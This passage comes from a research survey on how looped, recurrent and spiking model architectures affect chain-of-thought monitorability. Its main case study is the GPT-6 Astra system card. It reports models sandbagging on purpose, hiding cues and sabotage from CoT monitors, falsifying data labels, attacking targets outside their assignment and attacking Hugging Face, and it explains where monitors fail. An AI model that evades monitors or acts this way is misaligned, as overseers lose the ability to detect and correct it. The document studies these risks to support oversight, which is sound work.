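This has the same form as a single update, so a circuit can merge updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. About ten rounds are enough for a thousand tokens. Redwood therefore treats Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though software normally runs it one token at a time.

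A toy experiment suggests the same. A four-layer transformer and a four-layer Mamba read sequences of words such as "two" and "double". Their visible task was to add up the letters in the words, and they could write down the running total. They also had a hidden task, which was to keep track of a second number without reporting it until the end. They had to add two to it at "two", double it at "double", and keep only the remainder after dividing by five. The researcher expected Mamba to do better at the hidden task because it is recurrent, but it did worse.

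The explanation seems to be that each number in Mamba's state changes independently of the others. Suppose the state has one slot for each possible value of the hidden number. If the value is 2 and the next word is "double", slot 2 should switch off and slot 4 should switch on, but slot 4's update can't depend on slot 2. When the researcher let the slots affect one another, the model solved the task. That version would run very slowly on GPUs, so Mamba keeps its slots separate. A chip that ran such updates quickly would remove the obstacle, so this is a case where new hardware could lead to a less monitorable algorithm.

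However, the experiment's hidden operations can merge in pairs (adding two and then doubling is the same as doubling and then adding four), so the task doesn't strictly need one step per word. The experiment is better evidence of what very small models learn than of their theoretical limits. The transformers also fell well short of those limits, needing roughly three extra layers for each extra hidden step.

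A looped transformer can also become recurrent along the text, through its stored keys and values. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but, to save memory, stores keys and values for only five. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, so in loop 1 of the next token, the model reads results from the previous token's loop 6. Information has moved from a late loop to an early one without appearing in the text, and this can happen again at every token. The model's opaque depth therefore grows with the length of the text, even though no token gets more than ten loops.

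Huginn's developers describe a scheme of this kind. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice. Its developers tried sharing keys and values between the passes, but this produced a worse model, so the released version stores them separately. How much reasoning a looped model can do without writing it down depends on how it stores keys and values as well as on the number of loops.

Redwood worries most about designs like the full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds each token's final vector into the first layer for the next token, along with the token itself. Such a model can write normal text while a second, unreadable line of reasoning continues across the whole context. The effect has been modest so far. Raschka reports that in a test on a one-billion-parameter model, the design shortened written reasoning on maths problems without hurting accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after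 the model learned to follow instructions.

### More loops in the same model

Looped and ordinary models usually come from different companies, so comparisons between them also reflect differences in data and training methods. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang avoided this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) by changing only the number of loops within each model. They ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with four, six and eight loops, which gives effective depths of 96, 144 and 192 for the smaller model and 192, 288 and 384 for the larger.

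The study used eight tasks. In five (logic, science, engineering, health, and safety), the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (knowledge, preference, and legal judgment), the prompt contained a condition that the model should take into account. Another language model read each chain of thought and flagged it if it both mentioned and relied on this cue.

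A monitor shouldn't lose marks for failing to flag an answer that the model would have reached anyway, so the score includes a correction:

R = (pass rate with cue − pass rate without cue) / pass rate with cue

score = min(share of successes flagged / R, 1)

If a model passes 80% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, R is 0.75, so at least three quarters of the successes depend on the cue. If the monitor flags 60% of the successes, the score is 0.8. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over questions where the cue helped at each of the three loop counts.

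They repeated everything under two stress tests. One told the model to keep the cue out of its reasoning, and the other told it that a monitor was looking for the cue. These are the scores for the first stress test, in percent:

| Task | 1.4B: 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 2.6B: 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78 | 65 | 42 | 74 | 79 | 58 |
| Science | 41 | 33 | 24 | 52 | 56 | 44 |
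| Engineering | 54 | 48 | 44 | 47 | 51 | 43 |
| Health | 39 | 55 | 59 | 39 | 38 | 33 |
| Safety | 10 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 92 | 93 | 89 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Preference | 99 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Legal judgment | 93 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 90 |

The largest fall was on logic, where the smaller model's score dropped from 77.9% to 41.8%. In both stress tests, both models scored lower with eight loops than with four on logic, science and engineering. Wang and colleagues describe the other five tasks as relatively stable, which is fair for most of them, but the smaller model's health score rose by 20 points. On the three affected tasks, the larger model became slightly easier to monitor between four and six loops, then harder at eight. Without a stress test, the averages hardly moved, although both models' science scores fell by about 16 points.

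Neither lower accuracy nor shorter output explains the changes in monitorability. The models stayed about as accurate with more loops, and changes in accuracy had no significant correlation with changes in monitorability. The models also didn't write less. On logic tasks, the smaller model averaged 10,276 tokens with four loops and 10,592 with eight.

The way the models treated the cue changed with the number of loops. In one puzzle, a model had to match book chapters to students. With four loops, it openly worked towards the user's guess and referred to it 22 times. With six, it treated the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. Even with eight loops, the smaller Ouro must still have depended on the cue for most of its successes, because without the cue it solved only 13% of the logic problems, up from 8.5% with four loops.

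These results call for caution because both models run four loops by default, and a model trained to use eight might behave differently from one pushed to eight afterwards. The logic task was also small, with 50 questions before Wang and colleagues removed those on which the cue didn't help. A lower score under a stress test can also mean that the model got better at obeying an instruction to conceal, which is bad for monitoring but isn't the same as moving its reasoning into the loops. A monitor that read the final answer along with the CoT recovered about half of the smaller model's loss on the logic task.

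Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size, layer count or effective depth. With no stress test, it averaged 81%, while the others ranged from 66% to 77%. When told to conceal the cue, it averaged 79% and came second. This result can't show that looping is harmless, because the models differ in training data, attention design and ability, and because Nanbeige is a mild case of looping, with an effective depth of only 44. But it is evidence against the idea that every looped model will be hard to monitor.

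In a post of 18 September 2026, Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a co-author who writes as evhu concluded, more worryingly, that deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than ordinary CoT models, though the post's title limits the claim to one setting. According to Wang and colleagues, that work studied looping through post-training, whereas the Ouro experiment did not change the trained weights. The two results are compatible if training teaches a model to use its loops in ways that adding loops alone does not.

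### Better models also write less down

Looping is only one way to reduce a model's need for written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models could solve problems without a CoT and how well they could control its contents. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a CoT, but so did pretraining that made the base model better at predicting text (lower perplexity). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the CoT. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

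In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) similarly found a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and what the finished models could do without written reasoning. Raschka is less worried, arguing that a capable model's reasoning is shorter because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Raschka sees no strong evidence that looping produces misleading reasoning.

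Both views make it hard to tell whether architecture is the reason a new model is less monitorable than the last, because the new model is usually better trained too. They also imply that opaque serial depth can miss a loss of monitorability. Better pretraining doesn't lengthen the longest path, so a company could keep its architecture fixed and report the same depth every year while CoT monitoring became much less useful. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from several developers before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

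### Reading the loops directly

If more of the reasoning happens inside the loops, researchers could try to read it there with a probe after each pass. Fatima tested this in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters on a flawed task, in which some inputs leaked information that the model could exploit to earn reward, and then trained linear probes at every loop depth.

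The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 at every depth, but probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input embeddings, which no layer had processed yet. A single bit that recorded whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes were detecting the opportunity to cheat, which was plain from the input, and the loops added nothing. Fatima recommends that every study of this kind include a probe on the input for comparison.

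This is a useful warning about method, but we can't learn from a model this small on a task this easy whether loops in general contain anything worth reading. In a student project, von Busch (2026) adapted the logit lens to Huginn and had the model solve arithmetic and logic problems without written reasoning. The decoded answers changed from wrong to right over successive loops. Since the right answer wasn't in the input, the lens must have picked up some of the model's own computation, though decoding the answer to a sum as the model works it out is still much easier than recognising a plan to deceive.

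### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can calculate an open model's opaque serial depth from its published design, but for closed models they depend on the company. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report this depth for all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. That includes internal prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon before the company scales it up. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture. Interviews with staff and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, and a company could state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth.

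Redwood also wants companies to share evidence from monitorability stress tests, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts run their own. It would have each company publish a policy on which architectures the company considers risky and how it trades off performance against monitorability. Redwood admits that these measures would reveal some intellectual property.

Reports on depth would need other measurements beside them, because much can change while depth stays the same. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, another ICML 2026 paper, proposes four: how natural the CoT is, how faithful it is, how much a monitor detects, and how much the monitor gains from reading the CoT. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

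Redwood says it would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one, but it has no way to check. The only public information about GPT-6 Astra's depth is a statement from OpenAI's chief scientist comparing it with GPT-4's, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

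## GPT-6 Astra: a frontier model with recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, with recurrent depth, also called looping. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought (CoT). Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

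An obvious explanation is that looping let Astra do more of its reasoning out of sight. OpenAI denies this, but its later research supports only part of the denial.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the only figure he gave for the architecture (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to the same post. The system card's section on data and training doesn't mention the architecture. The evidence for looping is therefore a press report and comments from OpenAI staff about how far they had limited it.

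If the figure is right, Astra does not reason mainly in "neuralese", researchers' term for long reasoning in internal vectors instead of language. GPT-4 could do little reasoning in one pass, and a model twice as deep would still have to write down most of a long argument.

The figure doesn't show how Astra stores keys and values between loops, which determines whether hidden computation can build up along the text. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the model with more loops than the released version runs. Researchers doubled the loops in Ouro without changing its weights, so a company could train a model with many loops, release it with few, and raise the number later without building a new model. According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture in future.

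### Monitoring Astra under ordinary conditions

OpenAI tested three kinds of language-model monitor. The first reads the task and the CoT, and the second reads the task, the model's actions and its outputs. The third, a full-context monitor, reads all of this, as does the system that monitors Astra in production.

The tests come mostly from a suite that OpenAI introduced in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of its datasets in April. In some tests, the evaluators change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change affected the answer. In others, it has to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of its output, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is:

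g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases left alone)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that read only the CoT scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most CoT lengths. A large part of the overall gap arose because Astra's CoTs were shorter and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length, the gap mostly closed in three of the tests. This comparison makes Astra look slightly easier to monitor than it is in practice, because people choose an effort setting, not a CoT length. At medium effort, Astra's CoTs were much shorter than Sol's, and monitors scored lower on Astra in almost every test.

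Astra stayed harder to monitor even when it wrote at length in two tests, one of which involved destructive actions. In the other, a health question included the patient's own opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Ouro did something similar with a user's guess when researchers ran more loops. Ordinary models can also hide an influence this way, so the resemblance to Ouro doesn't show that looping caused Astra's behavior.

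Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this improvement is real, since Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often. In another test, the score rose because Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden act. The full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI relies on in production, did worse on Astra at most output lengths.

### Telling the model to hide its reasoning

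OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that a model could use against a monitor. The largest changes were:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its CoT, in OpenAI's test (CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its CoT, in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in maths without a CoT | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
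| Deliberate errors that a CoT monitor caught, when OpenAI told the model to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The first two rows show CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its CoT. The instructions are harmless, such as writing only in lowercase, but a model that can follow them might also be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. In one example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Thinking, Sol and Astra a physics question and told them to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters in their reasoning. All three got the right answer, but only Astra followed the instruction.

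The time horizon is the difficulty level at which a model solves half of competition problems, measured in minutes of human work. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data. AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more unclear phrases, although people can generally still follow its reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

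The last row is about sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also read the models' actions, caught almost no sandbagging by either model, even when they weren't told to evade it. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. This weakness is not new to Astra, since the monitor missed Sol's sandbagging too.

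Sabotage is easier to detect because it requires actions. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out a hidden sabotage task alongside ordinary coding work, Astra often evaded the CoT-only monitor. A sensitive monitor with full access missed very little, though OpenAI describes one successful sabotage that it missed. The production system sometimes failed to give sabotage its highest priority, the level that pages the security team. In a separate test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its CoT made it write less and lowered that monitor's detection rate, but the full-context monitor still caught every case.

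In the most reassuring experiment, OpenAI gave the models a difficult maths problem to solve secretly during a programming job. It chose problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor looking for irrelevant maths detected the work every time. So the central argument of Korbak and colleagues, that long reasoning has to pass through the text, still seems to hold for Astra.

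OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no CoT. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a harmful task can require written work without requiring *incriminating* written work. For example, an embezzler may need to write out the arithmetic but doesn't have to write that the money is stolen. Detection was easy for the maths monitor because any arithmetic was out of place.

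### Fewer warnings from a less informative model

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it considers the model better aligned than Sol. In its largest comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools and used a monitor to rate the severity of any misbehaviour. Serious flags, for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. Minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

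The number of flags could also have fallen because the monitor missed more misbehavior. OpenAI's production monitor reads the CoT, and full-context monitors were generally less effective on Astra than on Sol. Missed cases probably don't explain most of the fall in serious flags, because deleting data or disabling a security control leaves traces in the model's actions. They matter more for minor flags such as concealed uncertainty, where the actions alone may look innocent.

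In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra also wrote about being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this filter removes only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less.

Outside testers measured some behaviour without relying on the CoT. In a simulated research job, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. When the rules more explicitly disallowed it, the number fell to 2 of 500.

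On 9 September, OpenAI amended the card to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Later that month, it added appendices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and then for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Agents that act all day give a monitor far more to check than a chatbot does. Monitorability is also declining in more than one release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-deployment tests of frontier models that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI expected.

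### Was looping the cause?

Before the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from 6 September, that CoT monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and gave three. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls, which developers have to supervise. This makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

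The second reason is that Astra's control over its CoT increased during reinforcement learning. This was unexpected because OpenAI had found in March that its models struggled to control their CoTs, and that more post-training made them worse at it. The system card gives no settled explanation, but OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the difference in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the CoT.

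It was reasonable to suspect direct pressure, because OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the CoTs of some earlier models during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in those models, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

In OpenAI's study of 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues linked a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought to architecture and better pretraining, and its control over the chain of thought to later training. They call the measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

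This makes OpenAI's earlier statements easier to interpret. The system card's denial about architecture covers only controllability, which the November study also attributes to other causes. It doesn't cover Astra's ability to reason without a CoT. Looping would be expected to improve that ability, and the study does find that architecture affects it. Pachocki's remark on X can still be correct if monitoring would become harder even without looping.

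There is fairly good evidence that a decline can occur without looping. On OpenAI's controllability test, the score had already risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for Sol before Astra reached 60.9%. Raschka (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than Sol, a model in the same family, to reach similar performance. Nobody treats Sol's shorter reasoning as a sign that it is less interpretable. The comparison shows that a better model can write less without a change of design, but it doesn't explain why Astra's longer CoTs sometimes left out what had influenced the answer.

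Improved pretraining is the best supported of the alternatives to looping. Perplexity, the usual measure of a base model's quality, is:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

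Lower perplexity probably goes with more silent reasoning because ordinary text often gives results without showing the working. To predict the number after "the bill for all six came to", a model has to do the sum in a single pass. Pretraining rewards the model for improving at such predictions, even though nobody set out to teach it to calculate silently.

In the compilation of 5 December, draganover finds the same link between perplexity and silent reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their models, as OpenAI has. draganover also cites Astra's reported looping as an example of an architectural change that can further increase a model's ability to reason silently. The post therefore supports both Pachocki's argument about pretraining and the critics' argument about architecture.

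A correlation across models can't fully separate the two causes, because models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too. Looping may also be one reason perplexity falls. In the scaling experiments that Raschka covered, looping reduced the compute needed for training, and a developer could use the saved compute to train a better base model. Comparing models at equal perplexity would then miss part of looping's effect. Comparing them at equal compute would include that part but mix it with the effect of extra depth. Researchers would need to make both comparisons, using looped and ordinary models trained on the same data.

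The size of Astra's improvement doesn't settle the question either. Its time horizon without a chain of thought was more than eight times Sol's, but there is no known rule for converting extra depth into minutes of maths, and contaminated test problems could explain some of the increase.

### The fear of a precedent

Much of the criticism would apply even if looping had done little to Astra. According to Kahn, several safety experts were alarmed mainly because OpenAI's use of the technique could normalize it, leading other companies to adopt it and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, addressed this concern in a reply to Pachocki, considering the case in which OpenAI itself goes no further. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reacted more strongly to the first report, writing that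 if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But both Korbak et al. and the Frontier Model Forum had only advised developers to weigh monitorability when choosing an architecture, so a company could use a few loops and still claim to have followed the advice. Pachocki co-wrote the Korbak paper, which also advised developers to explain such decisions in the system card. OpenAI published a long account of Astra's monitorability but did not explain why it chose the architecture.

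Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave a practical reason for the concern. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. A model that reasoned in vectors would leave investigators with a list of its actions but much less evidence about why it took them.

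There is already commercial interest in much deeper models. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) point out that frontier models have had around 100 layers for six years, and they argue for designs that could reach ten million. Their method for increasing effective depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, and they project that this would rise to 3.1 times at 10^26. That projection covers six orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong. They also consider written reasoning a suboptimal way to give a model more serial steps. A company that agreed would adopt such a design partly to reduce written reasoning.

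This also limits how much OpenAI's example can explain, since other companies have a reason to build deeper models whatever OpenAI does. But a widely used model that is only slightly recurrent makes it harder to object to the next one, which may be only slightly deeper. Pachocki is worried about competition too, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. A shared limit on depth would address both concerns better than a ban on loops, since developers can get the same depth by adding layers.

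### What could replace written reasoning

One option is to make the CoT more informative again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a CoT for its mutual information with the model's output. In its basic form, this is:

I = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, CoT)

H measures uncertainty, so I is how much the CoT reduces uncertainty about the model's output. The researchers tested the method on three models whose CoTs had become less monitorable, one because its CoT had been compressed and another because it had been trained to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

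The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. But it does put optimization pressure on the CoT, which OpenAI tries to avoid. A CoT can also predict an answer well while giving the wrong reason for it, so Astra's plausible rationales on the health questions might score highly.

According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing a move beyond CoT monitoring. Pachocki hopes to combine CoT monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. The deception probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on Qwen's activations show that such monitors can work at a large scale. But a probe scores only the property it was trained to detect, while a CoT can reveal a plan that nobody anticipated.

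Anthropic is trying to recover some of that openness by translating activations into text. Its natural language autoencoders use two fine-tuned copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector:

h → description → ĥ

If the rebuilt vector ĥ is close to the original h, the description must contain much of the information in h. This works like a sparse autoencoder that uses sentences instead of numbered features. It has a similar weakness, because a good reconstruction shows that the second copy can use the description, but a person may still misunderstand it.

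The method should be possible in principle on a looped model, since it needs only a vector and a copy of the model to fine-tune. A monitor could translate the vector after each pass and look for changes. But a translation lacks the property that makes a CoT useful as evidence, which is that the model relies on it. A model reads its own CoT, so if it leaves out an intermediate result that it needs, its later reasoning is likely to fail. Errors or omissions in a translation don't affect the model's reasoning, so the monitor can't detect them by looking for failed tasks.

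For now, the best-performing substitute is to read the model's actions as well. In OpenAI's tests, this worked well for detecting sabotage but badly for sandbagging, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly. Developers could look for sandbagging by comparing a model's results across related tests, or by fine-tuning the model to see whether a hidden ability appears.

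### Reporting a loss of monitorability

OpenAI disclosed the decline as one of seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026), the short statement that accompanied the release. Disclosure was largely the company's own decision, but Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, so there is a case for making disclosure mandatory.

According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice already has signatories give the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues requested. The code is voluntary, but signatories, including OpenAI, agree to send the office a report on each of their most advanced models. The code gives a CoT that people find less legible as an example of information relevant to whether safeguards still work. Signatories should therefore report when a new model is harder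 to monitor, whether the cause is looping or better pretraining.

A filing to the AI Office isn't public, so outside researchers may learn no more from it than from a system card. A duty to report a decline in monitoring also doesn't limit how large the decline can be. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up outside training, but it doesn't specify that limit in the system card.

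## Neuromorphic and analog chips

The models described so far differ in design, but they all run on digital chips. Neuromorphic and analog chips change the hardware, mainly to save energy, because moving a model's weights between memory and processor can use more energy than the arithmetic. In Marr's terms, this changes the implementation but need not change the algorithm. The language models that researchers have adapted to such chips mostly keep the same algorithm, so most of what safety tools read is still there. More radical designs would remove it, but nobody has built one large enough to run a language model.

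### Neurons that spike

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number. A spiking neuron outputs either a brief pulse or nothing at each time step, and a neuromorphic chip does work only where a pulse arrives. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give one version as:

v_{t+1} = λ v_t − V_th s_t + x_{t+1}

Here v_t is the neuron's charge at step t, x_t is its input, and λ is the fraction of the charge that remains after the leak. The spike s_t is 1 if the charge has reached the threshold V_th and 0 otherwise. The neuron adds up its input and leaks a little charge at each step. When it spikes, its charge drops by V_th.

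Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the neuron starts with no charge. A steady input of 0.4 takes the charge to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.08, so the neuron spikes at step 3 and every third step after that. An input of 0.8 makes it spike at step 2 and then in two steps out of three. An input of 0.05 never makes it spike, because the charge levels off at 0.5.

A stronger input therefore produces more spikes and an earlier first spike, and a network could use either as its signal. For biological neurons, *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that researchers still debate how trains of spikes encode information. If only the number of spikes matters, an interpretability researcher can replace each train with its spike count without losing information. If timing matters too, a probe trained on spike counts could miss what the network uses.

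### Language models adapted to spiking chips

The largest language models in this family avoid the problem because their designers removed most of the timing. Pan and colleagues converted an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, into SpikingBrain-7B and a mixture-of-experts model with 76 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active per token. They trained both on about 150 billion tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX, and report that their performance is comparable to that of open transformers.

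They also removed the leak, because a decaying charge and a fixed threshold made large models unstable to train. Their neuron has an adjustable threshold and converts each activation into a whole number of spikes in one step. On a GPU, the model computes with that number. A neuromorphic chip could expand it into a train of spikes and skip the steps with no spike, about 69% of the total.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller successor with 5 billion parameters. They converted it from Qwen3-4B on Nvidia A100 GPUs, and it kept more than 95% of that model's average performance on general benchmarks. Coding the activations as spikes lowered accuracy by 0.69%. The savings reported for a neuromorphic chip, including 46.5% less power at one clock speed, come from a simulation.

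SpikingBrain2.0 writes each activation as a binary number with a sign and sends one bit per time step. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes a spike in the step worth 4 and another in the step worth 1. Write b_k for the vector of spikes in the step worth 2^k, and a for the vector of whole numbers. A linear probe with weights w then gives the same result either way:

w · a = 64 (w · b_6) + … + 2 (w · b_1) + (w · b_0)

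A researcher could therefore train a probe on a GPU and, in principle, apply it to the spikes on a chip, after allowing for the scale factors that turn whole numbers back into activations. Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors should also work on the GPU version, since the converted model still has layers and a residual stream. These are inferences from the arithmetic, as no published study seems to have tried any of these tools on SpikingBrain. Both models also replace most full attention with recurrent and local attention layers, which is probably a bigger change than the spikes, so the hybrid models discussed earlier are the best guide to what would happen.

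In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to running a language model on neuromorphic hardware. Loihi 2 is a digital research chip with 120 small cores. Each core has its own memory and sends messages to other cores only when a value isn't zero. A message can be a whole number instead of a single spike. The model has 370 million parameters and doesn't use attention. Each weight in its large matrices is zero, a fixed value or the negative of that value, so the chip can add, subtract or skip where a GPU would multiply.

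Abreu and colleagues took an existing model written for GPUs. The model was weak, averaging 39.6% on six standard benchmarks where random guessing would score about 33%. A transformer of the same size averaged 41.1%, and a Qwen model with 500 million parameters and better training averaged 51.1%.

Fitting the model to the chip required making one constant in the algorithm a thousand times larger, because the original value was too small for the chip's number format. This did no harm with 16-bit activations. With 8-bit activations, the average score fell by 10.7%, and the score on a set of easy science questions dropped from 42.1% to 26.8%, which is about chance. An evaluator who tested only the original GPU model would have missed this drop, so tests should use the version rounded for the chip.

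They ran a single block of the model on one Loihi 2 chip, and its behaviour closely matched a GPU simulation of the rounded model. They estimate that the full model would run at almost three times the speed of small transformers on an Nvidia edge device and use about half the energy. The match suggests that what researchers learn by inspecting the simulation would mostly hold on the chip.

Loihi 2 could also run models that would be harder to monitor. The model tested on it updates each number in its state separately, as Mamba does, which limits hidden reasoning, but the chip can update complicated neuron states quickly. Developers have a reason to keep this restriction, since Pan and colleagues say conventional spiking neurons, with their nonlinear recurrence, are poorly suited to large-scale training. As long as developers train on GPUs, they have to choose designs that GPUs can run, so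 a readable GPU copy of the model will exist. A chip that could also *train* large recurrent models efficiently would remove both the reason to keep the restriction and the guarantee of a readable copy.

### Interpretability research on spiking networks

Research on the internals of spiking networks began late and has mostly used small image classifiers. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) found only two major earlier works on explaining these networks. One obstacle is that many explanation methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives this as the reason only a handful of explanation methods exist for spiking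 systems. The router in a mixture-of-experts model causes the same difficulty.

Some researchers have used the spikes directly. The Spike Activation Map, from *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (2021), highlights the parts of an image where neurons fire in quick succession, and needs no gradients. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) uses the fact that spikes are either on or off. It expresses a small network for recognising handwritten digits as logical statements, then uses a solver to find pixels that are enough to guarantee the network's answer. Unlike SHAP, a popular method that estimates each pixel's contribution, this method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixels. Spikes are an advantage here because an ordinary network's continuous activations are harder to express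 in logic, but a solver's work can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

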